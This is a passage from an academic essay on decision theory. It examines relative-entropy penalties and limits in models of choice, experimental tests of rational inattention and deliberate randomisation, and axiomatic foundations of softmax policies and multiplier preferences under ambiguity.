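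Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, manipulated the default directly. They had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of three images, and measured the complexity of each person's policy by the mutual information between image and key. In one task, two of the images each had two keys that always earned a reward, and one of those keys also earned a reward for the third image. Participants showed a modest preference for the shared key, of about 0.3 standard deviations, though a person who considered each image separately would have no reason to prefer it. In another task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others, and participants who made mistakes on the rarer images leaned towards the frequent image's key, by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations.

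A tendency to repeat familiar key presses could by itself produce the same bias. But the theory also predicts that the bias will increase reward for people who can't keep track of every image. In the task with unequal frequencies, participants with simple policies gained more reward when they were more biased (a correlation of 0.32), while those with complex policies did not.

Time pressure also had the predicted effect. When Lai and Gershman cut the deadline from two seconds to one, policy complexity and reward both fell by about half a standard deviation, and mistakes shifted towards the most common key. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) extended the test to six images and seven keys, with deadlines of 2, 1 and 0.5 seconds. Each image had its own best key, and the seventh key was a safe choice that always gave a small reward.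 With less time, participants used simpler policies, tried fewer keys and chose the safe one more often.

Most participants earned close to the maximum possible for the complexity of their policies, but 13 earned less than they would have by pressing the safe key every time. Limited capacity can't explain this if the default is optimal, since pressing one key regardless of the image requires no information. The 13 used six or seven keys with little regard to the image, which looks more like a poor default than an optimal one.

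### Is mutual information the right charge?

Dean and Neligh (2018) tested the form of the penalty more directly in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Participants looked at a screen of red and blue balls and chose an action whose payoff depended on how many were red. They had no time limit, so they could get every answer right by counting, but many didn't count.

In the version of one experiment that Dean (2017) describes in *Rational Inattention in Economic Choice*, participants judge whether a screen shows 49 or 51 red balls, and a correct answer earns 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. If the two cases are equally likely and utility is proportional to points, a mutual-information penalty makes the log-odds of a correct answer proportional to the reward. Someone who is right 55 percent of the time for 5 points should then be right about 98 percent of the time for 95. Participants were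 more attentive when the reward was higher, and 81 percent showed no significant violation of the general theory, which penalizes information but not necessarily through mutual information. But they typically responded less strongly to rewards than a mutual-information penalty implies.

Another experiment found a more basic failure. In the formula for q(a|s), the state matters only through the utilities of the actions, so two states with the same payoffs must lead to the same choices. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) illustrates why this is implausible when the states are numbers of balls, since some numbers are much easier to tell apart than others. Dean and Neligh found that participants distinguished 60 red balls from 50 more reliably than 51 from 50, even though the payoffs gave them no reason to. The published version (Dean and Neligh 2023, *Journal of Political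 Economy*) reaches the same conclusion.

A fixed default fails in the same way, because its tilt also depends on the state only through utilities. Ortega and Stocker's model avoids this failure only because they fitted separate utilities to each puzzle, and those utilities can account for differences in difficulty.

According to *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), mutual information is the only charge in a broad class that treats states with equal payoffs alike, so replacing it with another charge from that class requires an assumption about which states are hard to tell apart. Dean and Neligh's best-fitting models group states into neighbourhoods and put a higher charge on distinguishing states that share more neighbourhoods. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) starts from Fisher information, which measures how sharply a signal changes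 when the stimulus changes slightly. It derives the S-shaped curves that psychologists see in perceptual tasks, where accuracy improves gradually as two stimuli move apart.

### Effort and resemblance

The experiments with balls concern what people perceive. A related objection is that relative entropy doesn't measure the effort of choosing either. Finding one item among 1,024 has a relative entropy of 10 bits whether or not the list is sorted, but it takes about 500 looks on average in an unsorted list and only 10 comparisons in a sorted one, if each comparison eliminates half of the remaining items.

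Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, accept that the resources a decision actually uses depend on the method. They define an elementary computation as a small transfer of probability that makes the choice less uncertain relative to the default, and treat any function that increases with every such transfer as a possible measure of resource use. Many functions qualify, but only relative entropy, up to scale, always gives the same total for deciding in stages as for deciding at once. The other divergences in the family they study give a value for deciding at once that is at least as large as the total for deciding in stages. Gottwald and Braun therefore suggest that relative entropy represents the minimum resources any method would need.

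This is a reasonable defence of relative entropy as a benchmark, but it means giving up the fixed conversion rate between utility and effort. The rate varies even in rejection sampling. In the example with a million options, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly doubles the expected number of draws, from 19 to 39, while the relative entropy rises by only about 40 percent, from 1.86 to 2.63 nats. The physical minimum isn't a useful rate either. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the 20 watts a brain runs on would be enough to erase several billion trillion bits a second.

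Relative entropy also does not depend on how similar the actions are. Suppose a person by default gives 20 tokens to a common fund 80 percent of the time, 21 tokens 10 percent of the time, and nothing the other 10 percent. Moving a tenth of her choices from 20 to 21 produces the same relative entropy as moving them from 20 to 0. If her default is always to give 20, any positive probability of giving 21 makes the relative entropy infinite.

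Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, propose measuring departures by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times how far it moves. The first move in the example then has a distance of 0.1 and the second a distance of 2. They illustrate this with data from a game in which groups of four people repeatedly decided how many of 40 tokens to contribute to a common fund. Most changes in a player's expected contribution were smaller than 5 tokens per round. They examined how the different measures behave on these data, but didn't test whether the Wasserstein distance predicts contributions better.

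The Wasserstein charge can also lead to abrupt choices in a single decision. Each token contributed in the game returns 0.4 to the player, so she gains 0.6 by keeping it. If she starts from her last contribution and considers only the current round, she should drop to zero when the charge is less than 0.6 per token of distance, and stay where she is when it is more. Charging for the square of the distance, which Evans and colleagues also allow, produces small steps. At a rate of 0.1, for example, she would cut her contribution by 3 tokens per round. But the players also raised their contributions, in roughly the same pattern as they lowered them. A selfish player has no reason to do this under either version of the charge, whereas the relative-entropy rule allows it because its choices are random.

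## Are choices made near a default consistent?

Someone who follows the free-energy rule may choose differently on two identical occasions, so theorists judge her consistency by whether her choice probabilities change sensibly when her menu, the set of available options, changes. Duncan Luce proposed the best-known condition in 1959. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between two options are the same in every menu that contains both. If a customer picks tea three times as often as coffee, she should still do so when the café adds hot chocolate.

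### Adding a third option

The penalty form satisfies the axiom as long as the default odds stay the same. Dividing the exponential tilt for option a by the tilt for option b cancels the factor Z and leaves

q(a)/q(b) = [p(a)/p(b)] exp((U(a) − U(b))/λ).

No other option appears on the right, so a newcomer takes probability from a and b in equal proportion.

The limit form violates the axiom. With a uniform default, a limit of 0.1 nats, and two actions worth 1 and 0, the decision-maker picks the better action 72 percent of the time, as with the coin. If a third action worth −10 is added, the uniform default gives each action a probability of one third.

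| | Worth 1 | Worth 0 | Worth −10 | Odds, first to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, either form | 0.72 | 0.28 | – | 2.6 to 1 |
| Three actions, limit of 0.1 nats | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Three actions, penalty of 1.06 per nat | 0.72 | 0.28 | under 0.0001 | 2.6 to 1 |

With the limit, she uses most of her 0.1 nats to avoid the terrible action and has little left to distinguish between the other two. With the penalty, she departs further from the default, by about 0.5 nats.

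The limit form also violates a weaker condition called Regularity, under which adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. Here the added option raises the probability of the action worth 0 from 28 to 41 percent. A popular explanation of random choice is that people always maximise utility but their utility function varies from one occasion to the next. That explanation cannot account for these choices, because an existing option that is best in the larger menu is also best in the smaller one, so such people satisfy Regularity.

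I wouldn't be right to call this irrational, though, if the limit represents a fixed amount of time.

A diner has one minute to order and learns that one of the dishes contains something she is allergic to. She will sensibly spend the minute finding out which one, then choose almost at random among the others.

### Duplicated options

Gerard Debreu raised the classic objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, and later writers retold it with buses. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take the red bus. The company then adds a blue bus on the same route, identical except for its color. Luce's axiom keeps her odds between the car and the red bus the same, so if she treats the buses alike, she now drives only a third of the time. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a version in which a language model picks among 11 equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of one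 another. With no reference distribution, the paraphrases together get about 91 percent of the probability.

A reference distribution can avoid this problem if copies share the original's default probability. Suppose the default assigns one half to the car and one half to the red bus. Adding a second bus leaves the car at one half and gives each bus one quarter. The two buses have the same utility, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the total probability of taking a bus stays the same at any λ. The odds of the car against the red bus double, which violates Luce's axiom in its original form. The axiom still holds relative to the default, since the odds divided by the default odds depend only on the two utilities.

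Someone has to decide beforehand which options are copies, and this is hard when two options are similar but not identical. Daniel McFadden's nested logit model, which Pitis recommends for such cases, puts similar options into groups and lets choices between groups be less sensitive to utility than choices within them. With ten paraphrases in one group, the odds of choosing that group over the remaining response are 10ʳ to 1, where r is the sensitivity between groups divided by the sensitivity within them. The paraphrases' combined probability is 91 percent at r = 1, 76 percent at r = 0.5, and close to 50 percent as r approaches zero.

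### Axioms for the entropy bonus

With a uniform default over n actions, KL(q‖p) equals log n − H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) is the entropy of q. Penalizing relative entropy then leads to the same choices as adding a bonus of λH(q) to expected utility. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, usually write the rule this way and call the result a softmax or Boltzmann policy. Pitis proves that an agent with at least three actions must follow it if the agent satisfies four axioms:

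1. *Expected utility for chance.* The agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence, for plans in which only the environment is random.
2. *Dynamic consistency.* Between two plans that start with the same action, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value afterwards.
3. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* (a) The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. (b) The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
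4. *Monotonicity.* (a) A better action is more likely. (b) Improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

Axiom 3(a) is a stronger version of Luce's axiom. The odds of a against c are the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. If ψ(d) is the odds when two actions differ in value by d, then ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. With only two actions, this product rule doesn't apply, so any increasing ψ would work.

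Axiom 3(b) determines the value of the menu. Let f(π) be the value lost by removing an action that the agent takes with probability π. Building up a menu of three actions must give the same total in whichever order they arrive, and Pitis shows that this, together with the exponential odds, forces

f(π) = −λ log(1 − π).

An action that the agent takes half the time is worth λ log 2 to the menu. Adding up these contributions gives a menu value of λ log Σ exp(U/λ), which equals expected utility plus λH(q). The entropy bonus thus follows from the axioms, without assuming that the agent maximises a sum of two terms. The first two axioms extend the result to sequences of decisions, if the agent is also assumed to average over chance in the same way when its own later choices will be random.

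Pitis acknowledges that the argument depends heavily on axiom 3(b), and this is the axiom most open to doubt. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose, and assumes that this value exists. An agent that is still learning may well benefit from keeping its options open. But the commuter would have to value a second, identical bus at λ log 2, and ten identical buses at 2.3λ more than one.

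The axiom also doesn't fit a rule with an explicit default. Suppose the decision-maker rescales her default whenever an action disappears. Losing action a then lowers her free energy by

λ log [(1 − p(a)) / (1 − q(a))],

which depends on the default as well as on q(a). It is negative for any action that she takes less often than her default would, so she is better off without it. At λ = 1.06, adding the action worth −10 lowers her free energy from 0.614 to 0.184. This is plausible if avoiding a bad habit takes effort, but in Pitis's system an extra option can never hurt. For a non-uniform default, Pitis suggests replacing 3(a) with a version in which the default odds multiply the exponential, as in the formula at the start of this section. That covers her choice probabilities but not the value of her menu.

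Even 3(a) is hard to defend as a general requirement of good sense. Thompson sampling, a respected method for learning by trial and error, violates it. The agent randomly draws a value for each action according to its beliefs, then takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose a is equally likely to be worth 5 or 2, and b is independently equally likely to be worth 4 or 0. Then a wins in three of the four cases. If we add an action known to be worth 3, a wins in two cases and b in one, so the odds of choosing a over b fall from 3:1 to 2:1. Pitis defends the axiom on more practical grounds, arguing that it lets a designer add or remove actions without recalibrating the agent's preferences among the rest.

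### Other ways to reward randomness

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study people who maximise expected utility minus Σ c(q(x)), where c is a strictly convex function. The entropy bonus is the special case c(q) = λq log q. They prove that, if every option has a positive probability, choices fit this model for some c if and only if an increasing function can rescale the probabilities to satisfy Luce's axiom. Only entropy gives probabilities that satisfy the axiom without rescaling. Pitis shows that assuming this additive form in place of axiom 3(b) leads to the same result.

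The penalty form belongs to the family even when its default is uneven, because λ log p(x) can be counted as part of the utility of x. In every model of the family, changing the menu moves the probabilities of all the remaining options in the same direction. The limit form does not belong to the family, because adding the action worth −10 lowers the probability of one existing action and raises that of the other.

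Some members of the family describe people who distinguish less between options when the menu is large. With c(q) = −log q, an option worth 1 is 1.62 times as likely to be chosen as a single option worth 0. If there are ten options worth 0, it is only 1.10 times as likely to be chosen as each of them. With an entropy bonus at λ = 1, the ratio is 2.72 in both cases.

### Preferring to toss a coin

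Unlike the tests so far, which concern how choices vary with the menu, the independence axiom concerns how she ranks her own distributions. Suppose two actions are equally good and her default is an even split between them. Under the penalty form, taking either action for certain departs from the default by log 2 nats, while tossing a fair coin between them matches it. She therefore strictly prefers the toss, by λ log 2, or 0.735 at λ = 1.06. This violates independence, which requires that if she is indifferent between two actions, she also be indifferent between either one and a mixture of them.

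The limit form satisfies independence, which the penalty form violates. The agent ranks the distributions within the limit by expected utility alone, and any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. With two equally good options, an even default and a limit of 0.1 nats, she is indifferent between any probabilities from 28 to 72 percent of choosing the first. She randomises only because the limit rules out choosing either option with certainty. However, the limit form violates Luce's axiom, which the penalty form satisfies.

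A defender of expected utility will call the preference for tossing a coin a mistake, because once the coin has landed, the person choosing takes one of two actions she likes equally. This seems right for a single deliberate choice, because picking either of two equally good options should take no effort. It is less convincing for habits, since someone who usually alternates between two routes may well find it an effort to take the same one every day.

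Another reply is to include the penalty in the description of the outcome. If each action x has utility U(x) − λ log [q(x)/p(x)], the average utility under q is the free energy, so the agent maximises expected utility. But each outcome now includes the probability with which it was planned, as in "takes the back road, having planned to with probability one half". Mixing two plans therefore changes every outcome in them, which leaves nothing for the independence axiom to apply to. Redescription is more convincing when the procedure itself matters. In Mark Machina's well-known example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright, and she can reasonably say that winning a fair toss differs from being the favourite. Pitis's solution is to apply independence only to chance. Someone else's coin toss between two actions is then worth the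 average of their values, while the same odds are worth λ log 2 more if they come from the agent's own choice.

Machina argued in 1985 that people might randomise because they prefer some mixture to each of its parts. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) develop this into a full theory in *Deliberately Stochastic*. Their decision-maker considers every distribution over final prizes that she could produce by mixing her options, and picks the best. She might prefer a mixture because she is unsure how much risk she wants, and a mixture is tolerable however much that turns out to be. Fudenberg and colleagues use a worst-case argument to derive the own-choice rule's entropy bonus from a similar worry. An imagined opponent chooses how much she will enjoy each option, and does most harm to the options she picks most often. Splitting her choices evenly between two options then guarantees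 her λ log 2 more than picking one.

The theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treats a taste for randomising as reasonable, but it doesn't support the free-energy rule. They prove that anyone with this taste must violate Regularity on some menu. Suppose someone likes to mix options a and b, and a third option is itself a lottery slightly worse than her favourite mixture. When all three are available, she ignores the third. If b is removed, she switches mostly to the third option, so a becomes less likely even though the menu has shrunk, which violates Regularity. The penalty form with fixed default odds never produces this pattern, because it satisfies Luce's axiom, which implies Regularity.

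The two theories differ because relative entropy is measured over actions, while the deliberate randomiser cares only about prizes. She gains nothing from an offer to toss a coin between two prizes already on the menu, since she could have mixed them herself. Under the penalty form, the offer counts as a new action. With prizes worth 1 and 0, λ = 1.06 and an even default over the three actions, adding it lowers the overall chance of the better prize from 72 to 65 percent. The limit form does violate Regularity, but deliberate randomisation can't explain that violation either, since a deliberate randomiser would never react to an option as plainly bad as the one worth −10.

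### Can an outsider exploit her?

Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, examines when a person who violates independence can be led to "make book" against herself by accepting a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Defenders of expected utility used to say that this could happen to anyone who violates independence. In Green's setup, an outsider who knows her preferences resolves her risks in stages, and at each stage offers to exchange the remaining risk for something she likes better. Green proves that a person who starts from a sure position is safe if she never prefers a mixture to both of its parts. If she sometimes does, then from some starting position the outsider can lead her to a plainly worse one. The penalty form sometimes ranks a mixture above both of its parts, so a person who follows it can be exploited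 in this way.

Suppose her employer assigns her one of the two equally good actions. An outsider offers to replace it with a fair coin toss between the two, for a fee worth 0.5. The toss is worth 0.735 more to her than the assigned action, so she accepts. Once the coin lands, she again faces one action for certain. If she evaluates it as before, she will pay for another toss, and after ten rounds she will have lost 5 and will still take one of the same two actions.

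This works only if she keeps judging a single assigned action against a default that is split between two actions. If she rescales the default to the options she has left, the assigned action has default probability 1 and incurs no penalty, so she won't pay anything for a toss. She could also decide in advance to accept the result and then refuse to reconsider it. Doing so is natural if the penalty represents the effort of deciding, because she has nothing left to decide once the coin has landed.

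Pitis's agent is a harder case, because it would give up as much as λ log 2 in utility to choose between two equally good actions instead of having one assigned. This is a loss only if choosing has no value to the agent, which is disputed. Under either form, the decision-maker is also open to threats. An expected-utility maximiser would ignore the action worth −10. A decision-maker whose default is spread evenly over the available actions would give up 0.43 in utility to have it removed under the penalty form, and about 1.7 under the limit form.

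### Do people randomise on purpose?

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one decision drawn at random. Participants answered some questions three times, far apart and without warning, and 90 percent changed their answer to at least one of them. They answered other questions three times in a row, knowing they would repeat, and 71 percent still changed at least one answer. Most of these participants said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. On some questions participants could also pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29 percent did so at least once. In a separate test with stakes ten times higher, half the participants varied their answers to a single question.

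These results count against effort as the main explanation, because someone who has just worked out an answer can repeat it without further thought. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, report that participants thought for a long time about the first of three consecutive questions and hardly at all about the other two, as if carrying out a plan. The experiment can't rule out that tastes shift between questions, as the 2015 paper acknowledges.

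People also randomise when the decision is important. The 2022 survey describes a German university admissions system in which applicants submit several rankings at once and only one, drawn at random, counts. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that 14 percent of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings even though they had no strategic reason to.

A taste for randomising is therefore fairly common, but it doesn't look much like the effect of a relative-entropy penalty. Participants in the lottery experiment randomised almost only on questions where neither option was clearly better, and differences in expected utility explained little of the variation. Under the penalty form with a given default, choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility. Paying for a coin flip is also puzzling, because a person who follows the penalty form can already randomise at her default odds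 for free. She would pay for the coin only if her habits favoured the worse option. Pitis's agent would value its own choice more than the coin's.

Early results in the survey suggest that people who like to randomise over gains dislike doing so over losses. The penalty form can't reproduce this through utility alone, since subtracting the same amount from every outcome's utility leaves a person's choices and the λ log 2 term unchanged. Agranov and Ortoleva also consider the possibility that people randomise because they can't compare the options. If so, the free-energy rule would have no single utility function to use.

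## Distrusting the model: worst-case rules and their axioms

A fair coin has another attraction for someone who distrusts her model of the world, because she knows its odds. The worst-case rules apply her distrust only to the probabilities of the states and leave stated odds alone. Let f(s) be the lottery that act f gives in state s, and u(f(s)) its expected utility at the stated odds. Multiplier and constraint preferences both take the worst case of Σ q(s) u(f(s)), with the same penalty or limit on q as before. The sum runs over states, so the adversary can tamper with the horse race but not with the roulette wheel. (Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues allow several reference models and penalize departures from the whole set.)

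### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and another holds 50 of each. A person wins $100 if she correctly guesses the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011), most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they strictly prefer to bet on the urn with known contents.

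Expected utility can't explain this. If she is indifferent between red and black in the unknown urn, she must give each a probability of one half, and then a bet on the unknown urn is worth as much as a bet on the known one.

The worst-case rules explain it easily. Let the state be the colour of the ball drawn from the unknown urn, with a reference probability of one half for each colour. Winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0.

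| Bet | Utility if red | Utility if black | Limit of 0.1 nats | Penalty of 1.06 per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, unknown urn | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.386 |
| Black, unknown urn | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.386 |
| Either colour, known urn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour chosen by a fair coin, unknown urn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bet on the known urn gives the same lottery whichever ball is drawn from the unknown urn, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the probabilities of that draw. With the penalty of 1.06, the decision maker would rather bet on an urn known to have only 39 winning balls out of 100 than on the unknown urn.

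In the last row, she protects herself by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives her an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The bet is worth more under the rule because the lottery in an Anscombe–Aumann act comes after the state. If she tosses the coin first and then re-evaluates, she has an ordinary bet on one colour, worth 0.386.

The known urn also lets an experimenter measure her distrust. Strzalecki compares someone with utility z for z dollars and a penalty rate of 1 with someone who trusts the model completely and has utility −exp(−z). They rank all bets on the unknown urn the same way, so those bets alone can't distinguish doubt from ordinary risk aversion. But the two people rank bets with known odds differently. The experimenter can therefore find the curvature of a person's utility from the sure amount she would accept in place of a bet on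 the known urn, and then θ from the sure amount she would accept in place of a bet on the unknown one.

### From independence to a worst case

The independence axiom, extended from lotteries to acts, would rule out these choices. If she is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, she should stay indifferent when someone mixes each bet half and half with a bet on black. But she values the first mixture at 0.5, because it hedges her bet by giving her an even chance of winning in both states, while the second is still just the bet on black, which she values at 0.386.

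A lottery that is the same in every state can't hedge anything, so a weaker axiom can allow mixing only with lotteries of this kind. In Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, the axiom is weaker still. For all acts f and g, lotteries π and π′, and mixing weights α between 0 and 1, weak certainty independence requires that

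if αf + (1−α)π ≽ αg + (1−α)π, then αf + (1−α)π′ ≽ αg + (1−α)π′.

If two acts are each mixed with the same lottery, replacing that lottery with another doesn't change their ranking, provided that the lottery's weight stays the same. In terms of utility, adding the same amount to both acts in every state doesn't change their ranking.

The other distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion. If she is indifferent between f and g, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as f. The remaining axioms are milder. She can compare any two acts, her preferences don't cycle, small changes in the mixing weights don't suddenly reverse them, she prefers an act that is better in every state, and she isn't indifferent among all acts.

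Maccheroni and colleagues prove that these axioms hold exactly when she ranks acts by

V(f) = min over q of {E_q[u(f)] + c(q)},

where c is a convex penalty on models whose lowest value is zero. They call preferences of this kind variational. The reason for the minimum is geometric. Let I(x) be the value of an act that yields utilities x in the various states. Uncertainty aversion makes I concave, and a concave function is the minimum of the flat planes that touch it from above. Because she prefers higher utilities, the slopes of each plane can't be negative, and because adding k to every state raises I by exactly k, the slopes add up to one. They are therefore probabilities, and the height of the plane where all utilities are zero is the penalty c(q).

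The family includes many decision rules, depending on c. If c is zero at p and infinite elsewhere, she maximises expected utility under p. If c is zero on a set of models and infinite outside it, she judges each act by its expected utility under the worst model in the set. If c is θ KL(q‖p), she has multiplier preferences.

### Certainty independence and the set of models

Gilboa and Schmeidler had earlier used a stronger axiom, certainty independence, which also allows the mixing weight to change. For every act f and g, every lottery h that is the same in all states, and every α between 0 and 1,

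f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1−α)h ≻ αg + (1−α)h.

Suppose that multiplying all utilities by the same positive number must also leave the ranking unchanged. If utilities were scaled up tenfold, a model's penalty of 3 would have to become 30 to preserve the ranking, but the penalty is fixed. Every penalty must therefore be zero or infinite, since only those values stay the same when multiplied by ten. The models with zero penalty form the set over which the rule takes the worst case.

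Constraint preferences satisfy certainty independence, but multiplier preferences with a finite θ don't. At θ = 1.06, as with the coin earlier, she prefers a sure utility of 1 to a bet on the unknown urn with a prize of 10. Now suppose the organisers have a 90 percent chance of cancelling whichever option she picks and leaving her with zero. The bet then yields an expected utility of 1 if she guesses correctly. She now prefers the bet, because its value is 0.386 and the sure thing is worth 0.1.

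In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) give certainty independence a statistical interpretation. A researcher is choosing between two estimators, and with some fixed probability an assistant will replace her choice with a third method that has the same expected loss whatever the data and the truth. The axiom requires her to choose as if the assistant weren't there. This is appealing because she should be thinking about the case in which her choice matters. A defender of the penalty can reply that a likely replacement lowers the stakes, so she needn't worry much about her model. That reply is more convincing if she never learns before the outcome whether her choice was replaced. If she learns early that her choice will stand, she will wish she had chosen the safer estimator.

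Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences determine a single closed, convex set of models, and Andrews and colleagues describe how to recover it from her choices. A model q belongs to the set if, whenever she prefers an act to a sure outcome, someone who trusted q would also prefer it. The set could be an entropy ball, meaning all models within a given relative entropy of the reference distribution p, but it could also be a polygon or a ball defined by another divergence.

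If an entropy ball is too small for the adversary to rule out a state, the worst-case model for every act is an exponential tilt of p, a property that could show up in choices. If there are at least three states, no other convex set with a smooth boundary has this property. Take any model q on the boundary of a set that has it. If q is the tilt that is worst for utilities u, then u must equal −log[q(s)/p(s)], up to a positive scale and a constant. Relative entropy falls fastest in this direction, and the boundary at q is perpendicular to it. Relative entropy is therefore constant along the boundary, so the set is an entropy ball.

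Someone could test this by observing how a person's willingness to make small trades between states changes with her holdings. But the property has no obvious appeal as a principle of rational choice, and Hansen and Sargent used a ball for a statistical reason.

### The sure-thing principle and relative entropy

Relative entropy can be derived from the axioms in its penalty form. The extra axiom is Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Write f_E h for the act that gives f if event E happens and h otherwise. The principle requires that, for all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E,

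if f_E h ≽ g_E h, then f_E h′ ≽ g_E h′.

If two acts agree outside E, their ranking depends only on what they give inside E. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who first checks whether an experiment assigned treatment properly. She will use one of two estimators if the data pass and a fallback method if they fail. Her choice between the two estimators shouldn't depend on what the fallback is.

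Strzalecki proves that a person for whom at least three separate events matter has multiplier preferences exactly when she satisfies both this principle and the variational axioms. The theorem includes the case where she trusts the model completely, so that θ is infinite, and it needs one more technical axiom when there are infinitely many states. Her choices determine the reference p uniquely, and they determine θ once the scale of utility is fixed.

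The proof has four main steps.

1. The variational axioms provide a utility function u, and adding the same k to every state's utility leaves rankings unchanged.
2. The sure-thing principle lets each state contribute separately, so she ranks acts by Σ p(s) φ(u(f(s))) for some increasing function φ. Uncertainty aversion makes φ concave.
3. By the first step, replacing φ(x) with φ(x + k) must give the same ranking. Two such functions give the same ranking only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so φ(x + k) = a(k)φ(x) + b(k).
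4. Differentiating with respect to x gives φ′(x + k) = a(k)φ′(x). Moving k units to the right multiplies the slope by the same factor wherever one starts, so the slope is constant or exponential. As φ is increasing and concave, it is either linear or, up to scale, −exp(−x/θ).

She therefore ranks acts by E_p[−exp(−u/θ)]. By the variational formula, this is the same as ranking them by the minimum over q of E_q[u] + θ KL(q‖p). The axioms do not involve relative entropy or logarithms. The exponential arises because she evaluates states separately and her ranking does not change when the same amount is added to utility in every state. Relative entropy is the penalty that corresponds to an exponential.

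Relative entropy passes the test because it can be split between an event E and its complement. The relative entropy of q from p equals the relative entropy between the probabilities they give to E and its complement, plus the average, weighted by q, of the relative entropies between their conditional distributions on each. The adversary's worst way to shift probability within E therefore doesn't depend on what happens outside E. With other divergences, the penalty for shifting probability within E depends on how much probability the adversary has already moved into or out of E.

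For example, suppose a model gives red, white and blue balls a probability of one third each. Act f pays 0 on red and 1 on white, while act g pays 0.37 on red or white. The two acts pay the same as each other on blue. We can compare the acts using relative entropy at θ = 1 and using a penalty of ½ Σ (q−p)²/p. With the second penalty, an act's value is its mean utility minus half the variance, as long as no outcome is more than 1 above the mean.

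| Penalty | Blue pays 0: f | Blue pays 0: g | Blue pays 1: f | Blue pays 1: g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.547 | 0.539 |
| Squared difference | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.556 | 0.536 |

With relative entropy, f is better in both cases. With the squared penalty, g is better if blue pays 0 and f is better if blue pays 1, even though both acts pay the same on blue. Strzalecki's theorem implies that every other divergence leads to a reversal like this for some acts, unless it ranks acts the same way as relative entropy or expected utility.

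Constraint preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, except in the trivial case where they reduce to expected utility. The principle would require the exponential form, but certainty independence requires that multiplying all utilities by ten leave the ranking unchanged. With a finite θ, the exponential form doesn't meet that requirement. The axioms therefore support using relative entropy as a penalty much more strongly than using it as a limit.

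This argument depends on what counts as a state. In another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. People usually prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets therefore reverses their ranking. If the state is the colour of the ball, this reversal violates the sure-thing principle, so multiplier preferences can't explain it.

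They can if the state is instead the contents of the urn. Suppose for simplicity that the 60 balls are either all red or all yellow, with equal reference probabilities. At θ = 1.06, a bet on red is worth 0.28 and a bet on black 0.33, while "black or yellow" is worth 0.62 and "red or yellow" 0.67. These values produce both of the usual preferences without violating the sure-thing principle, because the colour of the ball is part of a lottery with known odds in each state. A modeller who wants to apply the theorem therefore has to decide which probabilities the person distrusts before asking whether the principle is reasonable.

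### Partial trust in a statistical model

Multiplier preferences penalize departures from the reference model equally if they have the same relative entropy, but people often trust some parts of a model more than others. Andrews and colleagues consider an experiment run by two teams, where the researcher trusts only the first team to follow the protocol. If she uses the relative entropy penalty alone, she worries about both teams. If she instead only restricts the set of models to those in which the first team's data are sound, she treats it as equally plausible that the second team followed the protocol and that it made up all its data.

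Their solution, constrained multiplier preferences, combines a restriction with a penalty. The researcher considers only models that agree with hers on certain averages, such as the mean outcome among the first team's treated participants, and penalizes the adversary for relative entropy within that set. The restriction rules out particular kinds of error, however small, rather than capping relative entropy.

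They also give an axiom for combining the restriction and the penalty. It uses two imaginary versions of the researcher, one with only the restriction and one with only the penalty. The actual researcher strictly prefers an estimator to a fixed loss exactly when she can divide both the estimator's loss and the fixed loss between the two versions so that each strictly prefers its part of the estimator's loss to its part of the fixed loss. This works because adding two penalties is equivalent to dividing a loss between two people, each facing one of the penalties, in the way that minimizes the sum of their penalized worst-case losses. The axiom is less natural than the sure-thing principle because it refers to the preferences of two imaginary people, but it separates beliefs about which errors are possible from fears about the rest.

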